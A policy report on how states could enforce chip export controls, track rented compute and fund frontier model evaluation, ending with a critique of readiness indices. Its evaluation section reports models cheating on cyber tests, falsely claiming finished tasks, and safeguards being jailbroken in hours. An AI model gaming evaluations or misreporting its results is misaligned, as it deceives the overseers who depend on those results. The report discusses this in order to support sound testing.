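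| Prosecution | Specialist prosecutors | Offences that cover false end users as well as smuggling | Evidence a court will admit | Fines become a business expense |
| Sharing with other states | Liaison officers | Permission to pass on confidential trade data | Partners' customer lists and case files | Each government knows only its own part of the route |

American officers are unlikely to see most of these chips. Factories outside the United States make them, and a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller may each own them before they reach the user, according to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's CSET. Often only customs officers in a transit state could physically stop a shipment.

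Inspections after delivery can reveal missing chips that import records don't show. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, according to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. If none had been exported or scrapped, about 50,000 were unaccounted for. They may have been in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. An inspector with a list of serial numbers and the right to enter those places could have found out whether the chips were there.

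In-person visits take a lot of labour. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) recommends saving them for high-risk sales and using cheaper checks elsewhere, such as video tours directed by an auditor, though an operator could stage or fake these. Exporters or accredited private auditors could do part of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet. Chips could also report roughly where they are, as the proposed Chip Security Act in the United States would require.

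Investigators can also learn a good deal from public records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. This is a tiny part of the suspected trade, because C4ADS could count only chips named in the records. The records are still a useful source of leads for an office that cannot afford an intelligence service.

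### The resources of the leading enforcer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the most developed system for controlling AI chips. *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), a statement to Congress by the head of BIS, lists 299 positions and a budget of $122 million for its enforcement unit in 2026. Only 25 of the unit's officials are stationed abroad. The unit also has to police machine tools, aircraft parts and every other civilian product with military uses. In one chip case, prosecutors allege that smugglers diverted servers worth $2.5 billion, about 20 times the unit's annual budget.

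Kessler said the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle, and requested $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad for 2027. The proposed hiring suggests the mix of skills an enforcement agency needs. According to Mondaq, the bureau wants 290 more agents, 57 people to develop leads and support prosecutions, and 38 engineers for licensing. An agency head asking for money has a reason to stress shortages, but outside auditors have found weaknesses too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but that it had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs.

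Licensing has also slowed. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department that an average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023. The bureau handled 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than its annual average from 2019 to 2023. When Warren wrote, it had added no company to its main trade blacklist for nine months, after adding 465 entries in 2023. Warren, an opposition senator, blames the bureau's leadership, while Kessler blames a lack of resources. Under either explanation, a state that copied the American rules would still need to find the people to apply them.

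Penalties are another weak point. The maximum fine for breaking export rules is twice the value of the deal or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told Congress that this was too little to deter offenders, and a rough calculation supports him. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler who buys chips for $10 million might make $5 million to $10 million before costs, and would face a maximum fine of $20 million. On money alone, smuggling is profitable on average if the chance of a fine is below 25 per cent at the lower resale price, or 50 per cent at the higher one.

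If Epoch AI's median is right, most smuggling goes unnoticed, and some detected cases never end in a fine. Prison and confiscation deter smugglers more than fines alone, so a state needs criminal offences as well as fines. The United States has begun to use criminal law against smuggling. In March 2026 it arrested a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over the alleged $2.5 billion scheme, and he has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026).

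### Malaysia

Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 restricts trade in military goods and other strategic items. AI chips were not on the Act's list, but on 14 July 2025 the trade ministry began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country.

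The ministry could act at once because the law has a catch-all clause. The clause covers unlisted goods if there is reason to believe someone may use them for weapons of mass destruction, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. This is a weak basis for an AI agreement, which would also have to cover chips for ordinary commercial training. The ministry described the permit as a way to close gaps while it considered adding AI chips to the list, SpaceDaily reported at the time.

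Enforcement followed about a year later. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about US$13 million (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). In October they stopped a second shipment, worth US$12.2 million (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The paperwork misdescribed the goods in both cases, so officers must have had another reason to look or been able to recognise what they found. The seizures show that the permit rule is enforced to some extent, but their combined value is less than 1 per cent of the gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records for the two previous years.

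The larger weakness is in Malaysia's import controls. Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that the country requires no licence to import AI chips and does not make data centres disclose their end users. The government controls exports without having recorded imports, so it cannot tell when chips have gone missing.

Chip diversion became a political problem in Malaysia in November 2026, when Megaspeed came under scrutiny. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the company's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because no foreign authority had sent a formal request and there was no credible evidence. Three days later the ministry said it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country, and on 19 November it promised a review of past shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip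 shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to deal with them.

On 1 December a Malaysian minister told parliament that the country could not enforce the new American rules without knowing who imports the chips, and asked Washington for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). An American list would help with chips already in the country. For future shipments, Malaysia could compile its own list by requiring importers to declare AI chips.

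Weak records have already cost Malaysia money. Data centres made up 43.9 per cent of the investment it approved in the first half of 2026, and bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new ones had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. A country in that position has a commercial reason to improve enforcement even without a treaty, but it also has a reason to limit that enforcement. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing there.

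### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore has had a general law on strategic goods since 2003, but its best-known chip cases rely on fraud charges. In 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In November 2026 they charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Fraud law lets a state punish a buyer who lies to a supplier about where goods are going, even if the state has not adopted the foreign rule that led the supplier to ask.

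However, foreign companies and governments may hold much of the evidence. Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other firms. Meanwhile, Malaysia was waiting for a formal request from abroad. The responsible agencies in three countries each had part of the evidence, and none was obliged to share it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that evasion tends to happen in such gaps between national regimes. An agreement could close some of these gaps by requiring members to answer requests by a deadline.

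The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a 2021 law on goods relevant to weapons proliferation, but the biggest recent change in its access to advanced chips was a US decision. According to Warren's letter, BIS changed the UAE's status in 2026 so that the Emirati AI company G42 could obtain advanced chips without a licence, despite reported concerns about diversion to China. Removing the licence speeds up delivery, but it also removes the point at which the exporting state can check the buyer and demand a right of inspection, so preventing diversion depends more on the host's own records and inspectors. The UAE case shows that access to chips can depend on diplomacy as much as on a state's demonstrated capacity, though an agreement with published entry conditions might change that.

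### Renting chips from abroad

A company can rent computing power instead of buying chips, by sending its code and data over the internet to a data centre in another country and receiving the results. No hardware crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling estimate leaves out rented compute, which American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to use at the time.

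People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. It is unclear how much of that half runs AI chips, but a fifth of it could power roughly 110,000 H100s. If a treaty tracked chips but not who uses them, its members could have a complete chip registry and still not know who was training which models.

The United States moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026. A new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting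 GPU Remote Access* (2026). In effect, the government makes the sale of a chip conditional on who the data centre's future customers are. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had reported that specialists thought such conditions were workable for data centres abroad, but legally harder to apply to foreign customers of data centres inside the United States. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export law directly to cloud services.

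To comply, cloud providers have to know their customers, much as banks do. A provider would confirm who the customer is, trace the company's owners, and compare the stated purpose with its actual business. Avellar describes these checks as a good screen before a sale but not as continuous monitoring. Cloud providers already measure usage for billing and can cut off a customer at any time, which gives them an advantage over hardware sellers, who cannot recall a smuggled chip.

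Customer checks have two main weaknesses. An intermediary can rent chips for someone else, and a large job can be split into many small rentals. Tang and Tran report that if a customer can split a job across ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny may have to be ten times lower. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, that would mean checking every customer who uses 10²³. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a start-up renting 16 H100s would reach that level in about ten weeks. Providers would then have to compare accounts, payments and patterns of use across many lawful customers, including university researchers, which raises privacy concerns.

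The American rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, but for an AI agreement that limits training, it would matter more how much computing each customer uses, what for, and which member state is responsible for it. The host state would need a law requiring providers to keep this information and show it to officials. Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to supply some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, so some providers have begun to keep such records. Inspectors counting racks at a data centre could check those records on the same visit.

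## What does it cost to evaluate a frontier AI model, and which states need to?

Chip registries and customer records can show how much computing went into a model, but not what the model can do, such as break into a bank's network or guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Finding that out requires model evaluation, the structured testing of a model's abilities and behaviour. If an agreement's rules depend on what models can do, somebody has to run these tests, and the other members need a reason to believe the results.

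### What goes into an evaluation

An evaluator first needs access to the model. The public version has safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal does not prove that the model lacks the ability. Evaluators therefore try to get past the safeguards or ask the developer for a version without them. Getting past the safeguards can be quick. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. For an unreleased model, the evaluator needs the developer's consent or a legal right of access.

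Evaluators then prepare tests, including private ones, because a model may have seen published tests during training. Each private test needs a realistic task, a solution known to work and a reliable way to grade attempts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had to repair faults in their own earlier tests while building the 77 long computer tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. Running models while developing tests can be fairly cheap. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge scientific ideas, cost $11,364 in model fees to develop. Paying people to write and check the tasks usually costs more.

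Evaluators have to know the field they are testing. A programmer can see whether a simulated cyberattack worked, but only a biologist can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would help someone make a pathogen or merely sounds plausible. The Star describes AISI's staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. Such specialists are hard to recruit on government pay.

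Tests of dangerous abilities also need secure facilities. Testers must keep a model that is hacking a practice network from reaching a real one, and they must protect both the unreleased model and the private tests from theft. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

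Finally, somebody has to interpret the results. *Transect* (2026) points out that a final score doesn't show abandoned strategies, recoveries or attempts to game the test. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Models' reports of their own success are also unreliable. In Li and colleagues' tests, 92 per cent of claims to have finished a task came from runs that never passed the check. Software can search the records for suspicious behaviour, but a person still has to decide whether a score reflects real ability.

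### Why longer tasks cost more

Developers charge for use of their models by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. A single test run is often cheap. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of a hacking test with a limit of 50 million tokens at about $10, and the maximum below $60. Runs by Irregular, a company that collaborated on the study, cost from under $1 to nearly $100.

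Evaluation costs grow because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on 36 research tasks three times each, for a total of 756 runs. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass through a common set of programming tasks costs several hundred dollars for a frontier model, and that a harder set can cost more than $2,200. One pass through *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research skills, cost over $300 in model fees and about $360 in rented computing.

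Evaluations cost far more when they use long tasks or test the strongest models. Li and colleagues gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 tasks. Running all the tasks once cost about $285 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, $5,200 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra, which performed best. These estimates use list prices and leave out the discount that developers often give for text a model has already processed.

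Cost rises faster than time because an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, normally resends the history of its work at every step. Suppose that each step adds *c* tokens to the history. The agent then sends *c* tokens at the first step, 2*c* at the second, and so on, so *n* steps use

*c* (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *c n* (*n* + 1) / 2

tokens. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the bill. In a long run divided into three equal parts, the parts would account for about 11, 33 and 56 per cent of the cost. Li and colleagues measured 18, 31 and 51 per cent for the three hours, which is close to this simple model. The third hour took half the money and produced only 21 per cent of the solutions.

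An evaluation that stops too early can underestimate what a model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest hacking task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time. The estimate rose from about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If an agreement restricted models capable of hacking tasks that take an expert a full day, the same model could pass or fail depending on the evaluator's budget.

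Longer tasks also require more tokens. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The fitted relationship is a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. AISI has shown this only for hacking and software tasks. On a test of medical questions, extra tokens soon stopped helping.

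Testing costs more when a model succeeds only rarely. If a model can carry out a dangerous task once in 100 attempts, an evaluator needs 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, the same as the number of racks an inspector had to check to find a 1 per cent fraud. At $400 an attempt, roughly the average for GPT-6 Astra in Li and colleagues' tests, 299 attempts at one task would cost about $120,000.

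Better methods can save some of this money. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a free tool that ends testing once a result is precise enough. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 per cent without changing the estimated scores. The saving may be smaller for long agent tasks, where evaluators usually plan fewer attempts. The tool is also designed to require more data when successes are very rare.

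### What existing institutes can spend

The UK institute is the largest of the government bodies compared here. It has £66 million a year (about $89 million) and more than 100 technical staff, according to AISI. It also has priority access to public supercomputers that cost over £1.5 billion. By mid-2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for it.

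The institute's mandate is to test models, advise ministers and research ways to make AI safer, so its budget covers much more than evaluations. Even a well-funded institute depends on stable government. Computer Weekly reported that the UK government disbanded DSIT in July 2026, and that a member of the House of Lords warned such reorganisations take 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models.

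The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding at $11 million and the request for the 2027 financial year at $28 million. The increase would pay for work on cyber, chemical and biological threats and for analysis of Chinese models. CAISI's focus areas also include promoting the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China (NIST, 2026), so other states could reasonably ask whether it would be equally strict with American and Chinese models.

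Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) explains that the new institute is an advisory body with no AI-specific regulation behind it and no explicit mandate for verification. The government's agreement with Anthropic provides for joint safety evaluations, which gives the institute a connection to a frontier developer that its budget alone would not buy.

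Middle-income countries have begun to organise this work too. In January 2025, India announced an AI safety institute that divides research among universities and other partners, which avoids the cost of building one large laboratory. Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Membership lets its officials join discussions of testing methods, but does not by itself provide a laboratory that can run the tests.

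### Three annual budgets

How much a state would need depends on what it wants its evaluators to do. The first team in the table below can read other people's evaluations and ask informed questions about them. The second can repeat selected tests on already available models. The third can test unreleased frontier models for several kinds of danger.

The budgets assume that each employee costs $250,000 a year, including pay, pension, equipment and an ordinary office. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, gives a range of $125 to $190 an hour for an experienced British cyber specialist, which comes to $200,000 to $304,000 for 1,600 hours of work. The $250,000 figure is near the middle of that range, but it is only a starting point because the hourly range is a blogger's estimate.

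| Annual cost | Read and question results | Repeat selected tests | Test unreleased frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at $250,000 | 5 people: $1.25m | 20 people: $5.0m | 130 people: $32.5m |
| Model use | Small trials: $0.05m | 3,000 runs: $0.5m | 48,000 runs: $19.2m |
| Outside specialists at $150 an hour | None | 2,000 hours: $0.3m | 20,000 hours: $3.0m |
| Secure premises | None | $0.5m | $5.0m |
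| Training and travel | $0.05m | $0.2m | $1.0m |
| **Total** | **$1.35m** | **$6.5m** | **$60.7m** |

The smallest team would have two machine-learning engineers, a statistician, a cyber specialist and a biologist. The middle team would test six models a year on 100 tasks, with five attempts at each. Four of the models would cost $50 a run, about the average in Li and colleagues' tests, and the other two would cost $400 a run. The largest team would have 100 technical staff and 30 people for security, law and administration. It would test 12 models a year, roughly the UK institute's pace so far, on 400 tasks with ten attempts at each, at $400 a run. The amounts for premises and travel are guesses, and secure premises could easily cost twice as much.

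These totals are plausible when compared with the budgets of existing institutes. The third is about two-thirds of the UK institute's funding, which also covers research and grants. Australia's annual funding of about US$5 million falls between the first two totals. CAISI's $11 million falls between the second and third, but excludes whatever other American agencies spend on reviewing models.

Staff account for more than three-quarters of the cost at the first two levels, so a country with lower wages can save a lot. If each employee cost $80,000 and nothing else changed, the first team would cost $0.5 million and the second $3.1 million. The third would still cost $38.6 million, because model use is priced in dollars. Lower-paid staff may also be hard to keep, since foreign companies recruit the same people.

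The cost of model use is the part of the third budget most likely to change. If the tasks became ten times as long and prices stayed the same, it would rise from $19.2 million to between $96 million and $192 million. Falling token prices would offset some of that increase. If early stopping cut the number of runs by even 57 per cent, today's cost would drop to about $8 million. The budget covers only ten attempts at each task, so the team would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing an ability that appears once in 100 attempts.

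Developers could pay for the model use. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will support Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits, alongside £100 million of public money. An evaluation institute with a similar arrangement could run many more tests, but it would depend on the companies it was judging. An agreement could reduce this dependence by fixing the amount of free use in advance, so a company could not cut it after an unwelcome result.

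### Money does not buy access

A state could fund the largest of these teams and still lack access to unreleased models. The UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Its access depends on voluntary agreements with developers.

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. A research programme can absorb a gap of that length more easily than a test that has to finish before a model's release. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that in June the American government had gone further by ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable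 models. The government later lifted that restriction too.

Some British politicians want stronger powers. According to Westminster Brief, Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked ministers whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, and the minister referred to continuing conversations about policy. A law could require developers to submit models before selling them in Britain. It would work best on a company that needed the British market and whose own government did not object. If the US government forbade a company to share a model and the British government required it, the company would probably obey the US government and delay its British release.

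An agreement could guarantee access to models for testing, which national spending cannot. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have agreed to testing by the inspectorate's officials, and neither could withdraw access, even for a few weeks, without violating the agreement. For a state outside the two leading powers, that right may be more useful than a larger evaluation budget.

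Any state can test models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are free to download. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A team without special access can therefore learn roughly what frontier models could do about half a year ago. But these tests can't show whether a particular unreleased model is safe, because two models with similar scores may behave quite differently.

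### Which states need their own evaluators?

There is a good case that only developer states need to evaluate frontier models. They have the models and the companies, and an inspectorate could test on behalf of everyone else. If 50 members each built the largest team, they would spend about $3 billion a year and need 5,000 technical specialists, mostly to repeat the same work. Each additional laboratory would also be another place where an unreleased model or a dangerous biology test could leak. A state that trains no frontier models has none to submit for testing, and it may have more urgent uses for its few engineers.

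But such a state would have to take the results on trust. Suppose American evaluators report that a Chinese model can do hacking tasks that would take an expert 14 hours, and Chinese evaluators put the figure at two. Both could be reporting honestly if the Americans let the model use 50 million tokens and the Chinese allowed only 2.5 million. A government asked to support sanctions would need someone who knew to ask about the token limit, how many attempts the evaluators made, whether the model cheated and whether its safeguards were switched off. Without that person, it would probably side with whichever power it already trusted.

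States without frontier companies may even make more credible evaluators. The Lowy Institute article argues that Australia has no laboratory to favour and no frontier programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. It compares AI with the nuclear test ban, for which Australia hosts 21 monitoring facilities despite having no nuclear weapons. The article acknowledges that the comparison is limited because Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. Skill and access are also problems. A seismic station can record a distant explosion without the permission of the state that caused it, but an evaluator needs access to the model.

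States have a much stronger case for being able to read evaluation results than for producing their own. The smallest team costs about a forty-fifth as much as the largest and could catch the mistakes most likely to mislead a minister. It could not catch evaluators who invented their results, because that requires someone independent to repeat the test. A few capable members could do this for the rest through joint testing.

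A state that develops frontier models should be fully able to test unreleased ones, because it has to police its own companies before any inspector arrives. The United States and China could afford this many times over. A large chip host's most important duties concern what its data centres are running, so it needs inspectors and customer records more than biologists. It still has good reason to pay for a small reading team, and a rich host might also want to repeat tests. A trade and transit hub's duties require evaluators even less, but it may want the same small team if it expects to vote on disputed results.

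A state with few chips should not have to employ evaluators to join the agreement. Even the cheapest team, at $0.5 million a year on local wages, would compete for money with the customs officers and registry staff the state needs to keep its own promises. But the state should have the right to see how evaluators obtained a result, including the token limits and the number of attempts, and to send that record to an expert of its choice.

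## Can an index show whether a state is ready?

Members of an AI agreement would have to judge many applicants on their chip records, export enforcement and other abilities. One published number for each state would make this easier. Several organisations already publish AI readiness indices, which are scores or rankings meant to show how well prepared a state is, but no published index appears to rate states on their ability to carry out the duties an AI agreement would create.

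### What the existing indices measure

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, has published eight editions of its Government AI Readiness Index. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. They assessed how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, which has little to do with whether it could keep to limits on AI.

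A country with a high score can have heavier treaty duties. A country scores higher on the infrastructure pillar if it has plenty of compute, but under an AI agreement every new data centre adds chips to register and racks to inspect. Tuvalu ranks 169th in the index but would probably have almost nothing to declare. Malaysia ranks 38th despite the gap in its import controls.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also measures readiness to adopt AI. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 economies as of 2023. It converts each indicator *x* to a scale from 0 to 1 using

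(*x* − *x*ₘᵢₙ) / (*x*ₘₐₓ − *x*ₘᵢₙ),

where the minimum and maximum come from the full set of countries. It then averages the indicators within four dimensions (digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks) and averages the four results. The indicators include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post and how freely firms set wages. Several rest on people's perceptions, and the IMF advises against using the index for ranking.

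Low trade barriers raise a country's IMF score. Requiring a licence to import AI chips would help a registry office, but it would probably lower this score if it had any effect. In December 2024 the IMF also withdrew Taiwan's overall score for lack of data, so the index has no overall rating for the place that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips.

Even indices of AI adoption can disagree. Oxford Insights gives France 97 out of 100 for public sector adoption and ranks it second in the world overall. But Min (2026) reported for Euronews that France came last in another 2026 index and that nearly half of its public servants had never used AI at work. That index used a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries (Castro, 2026, *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI*). Oxford's adoption score covers digital policy and online services, so both results may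 be accurate, since a government can have excellent plans that its staff do not follow.

The Peddling Peril Index measures something closer to a treaty duty. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, uses it to rank countries on their strategic trade controls, the laws and enforcement meant to keep goods useful for weapons from the wrong buyers. A good rank would be some evidence that a state can enforce export rules on AI chips, but not that it can count the chips within its borders or get inspectors into a data centre. Like Malaysia's catch-all clause, the controls behind that rank may also be too narrow to cover commercial AI chips.

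### Did preparedness scores predict the pandemic?

The best evidence on whether readiness scores predict performance comes from public health, where two sets of scores were available shortly before COVID-19 spread. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, first published in October 2019, rated 195 countries using 140 questions. The Joint External Evaluation (JEE), a voluntary review supported by the World Health Organization, covers 19 technical areas.

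*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky et al., 2020) tested whether countries rated as better prepared found their first COVID-19 case sooner and had fewer deaths. Among the 26 countries outside China that had reported cases by 20 February 2020, the median time from 31 December to the first case was 26 days in the GHS Index's highest category and 27 in its lowest. With Nepal excluded as an outlier, the expected volume of infected air travellers from China explained most of the variation in timing. By July, countries with higher scores had reported slightly more deaths per million people, with correlations of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. After adjustment for other factors, including the share of people over 65, neither score predicted deaths.

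The detection result is weaker than it looks because only two of the 26 countries were in the lowest category, and the 26 could not include a country that had the virus but had not yet detected it.

Reported deaths have a similar problem, because a country with better laboratories and records counts more of its dead. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared official counts with modelled estimates of the true numbers. Official figures included about 75 per cent of estimated COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries but only 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. After adjustment for this undercounting and for age and income, a 10 per cent higher GHS score was associated with about 16 per cent fewer deaths in the first 100 days and 10 per cent fewer in the first 300 days, though the 300-day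 estimate was only just distinguishable from zero.

This is a serious objection to the early studies, but it depends on the quality of the modelled estimates. One of the researchers also works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the GHS Index.

The result also depends on when the test is done. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared index scores with death rates in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher scores went with lower death rates, as the index's makers would have expected. Even a correlation of that size leaves about 70 per cent of the variation in death rates unexplained (1 − 0.55²).

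*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used deaths from all causes in 59 countries instead of official COVID-19 counts. Countries with higher GHS scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. The paper concludes that the score is a better sign of a country's general capacity than a predictor among similar countries. But splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any real effect harder to detect, so this result does not refute Ledesma and colleagues.

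The GHS Index probably contained some information about performance, but much of it overlapped with national wealth, and members of an AI agreement could look up an applicant's income without building an index. However, Jang and colleagues found that early detection, one of the index's six parts, was linked to lower excess deaths when they considered all six together, which is a reason to measure the particular ability an agreement needs.

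The counting problem would also affect any attempt to validate an AI readiness score. If researchers compared scores with the number of missing chips each state reported, states with good registries would look worst, because they would notice more losses. A fair test would need evidence from outside the state, such as sellers' records or its trading partners' customs data.

### Europe's AI Act as a smaller test

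The European Union's AI Act offers a test closer to the subject. It required every member state to designate two authorities by 2 August 2025: a market regulator to supervise AI systems on the market, and an authority to oversee the bodies that certify high-risk systems. By 3 September, only seven of the 27 states had notified the European Commission of a market regulator, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law, classed nine states as having designated both kinds of authority, 12 as having made partial progress, and six as having designated neither.

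The table sorts the 27 states into three equal groups by their rank in the 2025 Oxford index.

| Oxford rank among EU states | Notified a regulator by 3 September 2025 | Both authorities designated by June 2026 | Partial progress | None designated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top nine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle nine | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Bottom nine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The ranking barely predicted which states would act. The three highest-ranked states, France, the Netherlands and Germany, had only draft laws in June 2026. Estonia scored 99.6 for public sector adoption but had designated no authority. Cyprus, ranked 22nd of the 27, had notified one within a month of the deadline.

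The index's governance pillar does slightly better. Its average score was 85 for states that had designated both authorities, 84 for those with partial progress and 79 for those with none. The last group has only six states, too few to put much weight on its average. Iida and colleagues published their corrected scores after the deadline, so the comparison is not a true forecast, and some governance scores may already have reflected preparations for the AI Act.

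A late designation does not prove that a state lacks capacity. Kroet (2025) reported that German regulators urged the government to appoint an authority, so Germany seems to have been waiting for a political decision and a law. By June 2026, all 27 states had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the same Act. A capacity score can't show how willing a government is to act or how long its parliament will take.

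Even the count of states that have complied depends on how compliance is defined. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine because a Danish law naming the authorities took effect on the day of the deadline. But the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* still listed no Danish contact point in spring 2026, and in August B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor. An assessor recording whether Denmark had designated an authority would have to choose between these accounts, and would still not know whether the authority had any staff.

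### How an average hides a fatal gap

Suppose assessors score an applicant on four duties: 80 for its chip register, 75 for admitting inspectors, 85 for its laws and 20 for export enforcement. Three common ways of combining the scores give quite different results.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (80 + 75 + 85 + 20) / 4 | 65 |
| Geometric mean | (80 × 75 × 85 × 20)^(1/4) | 56.5 |
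| Minimum | Lowest of the four | 20 |

Another state that scored 65 on every duty would have the same arithmetic mean. But smugglers could empty the first state's data centres even if its officials had kept excellent records of the hardware inside.

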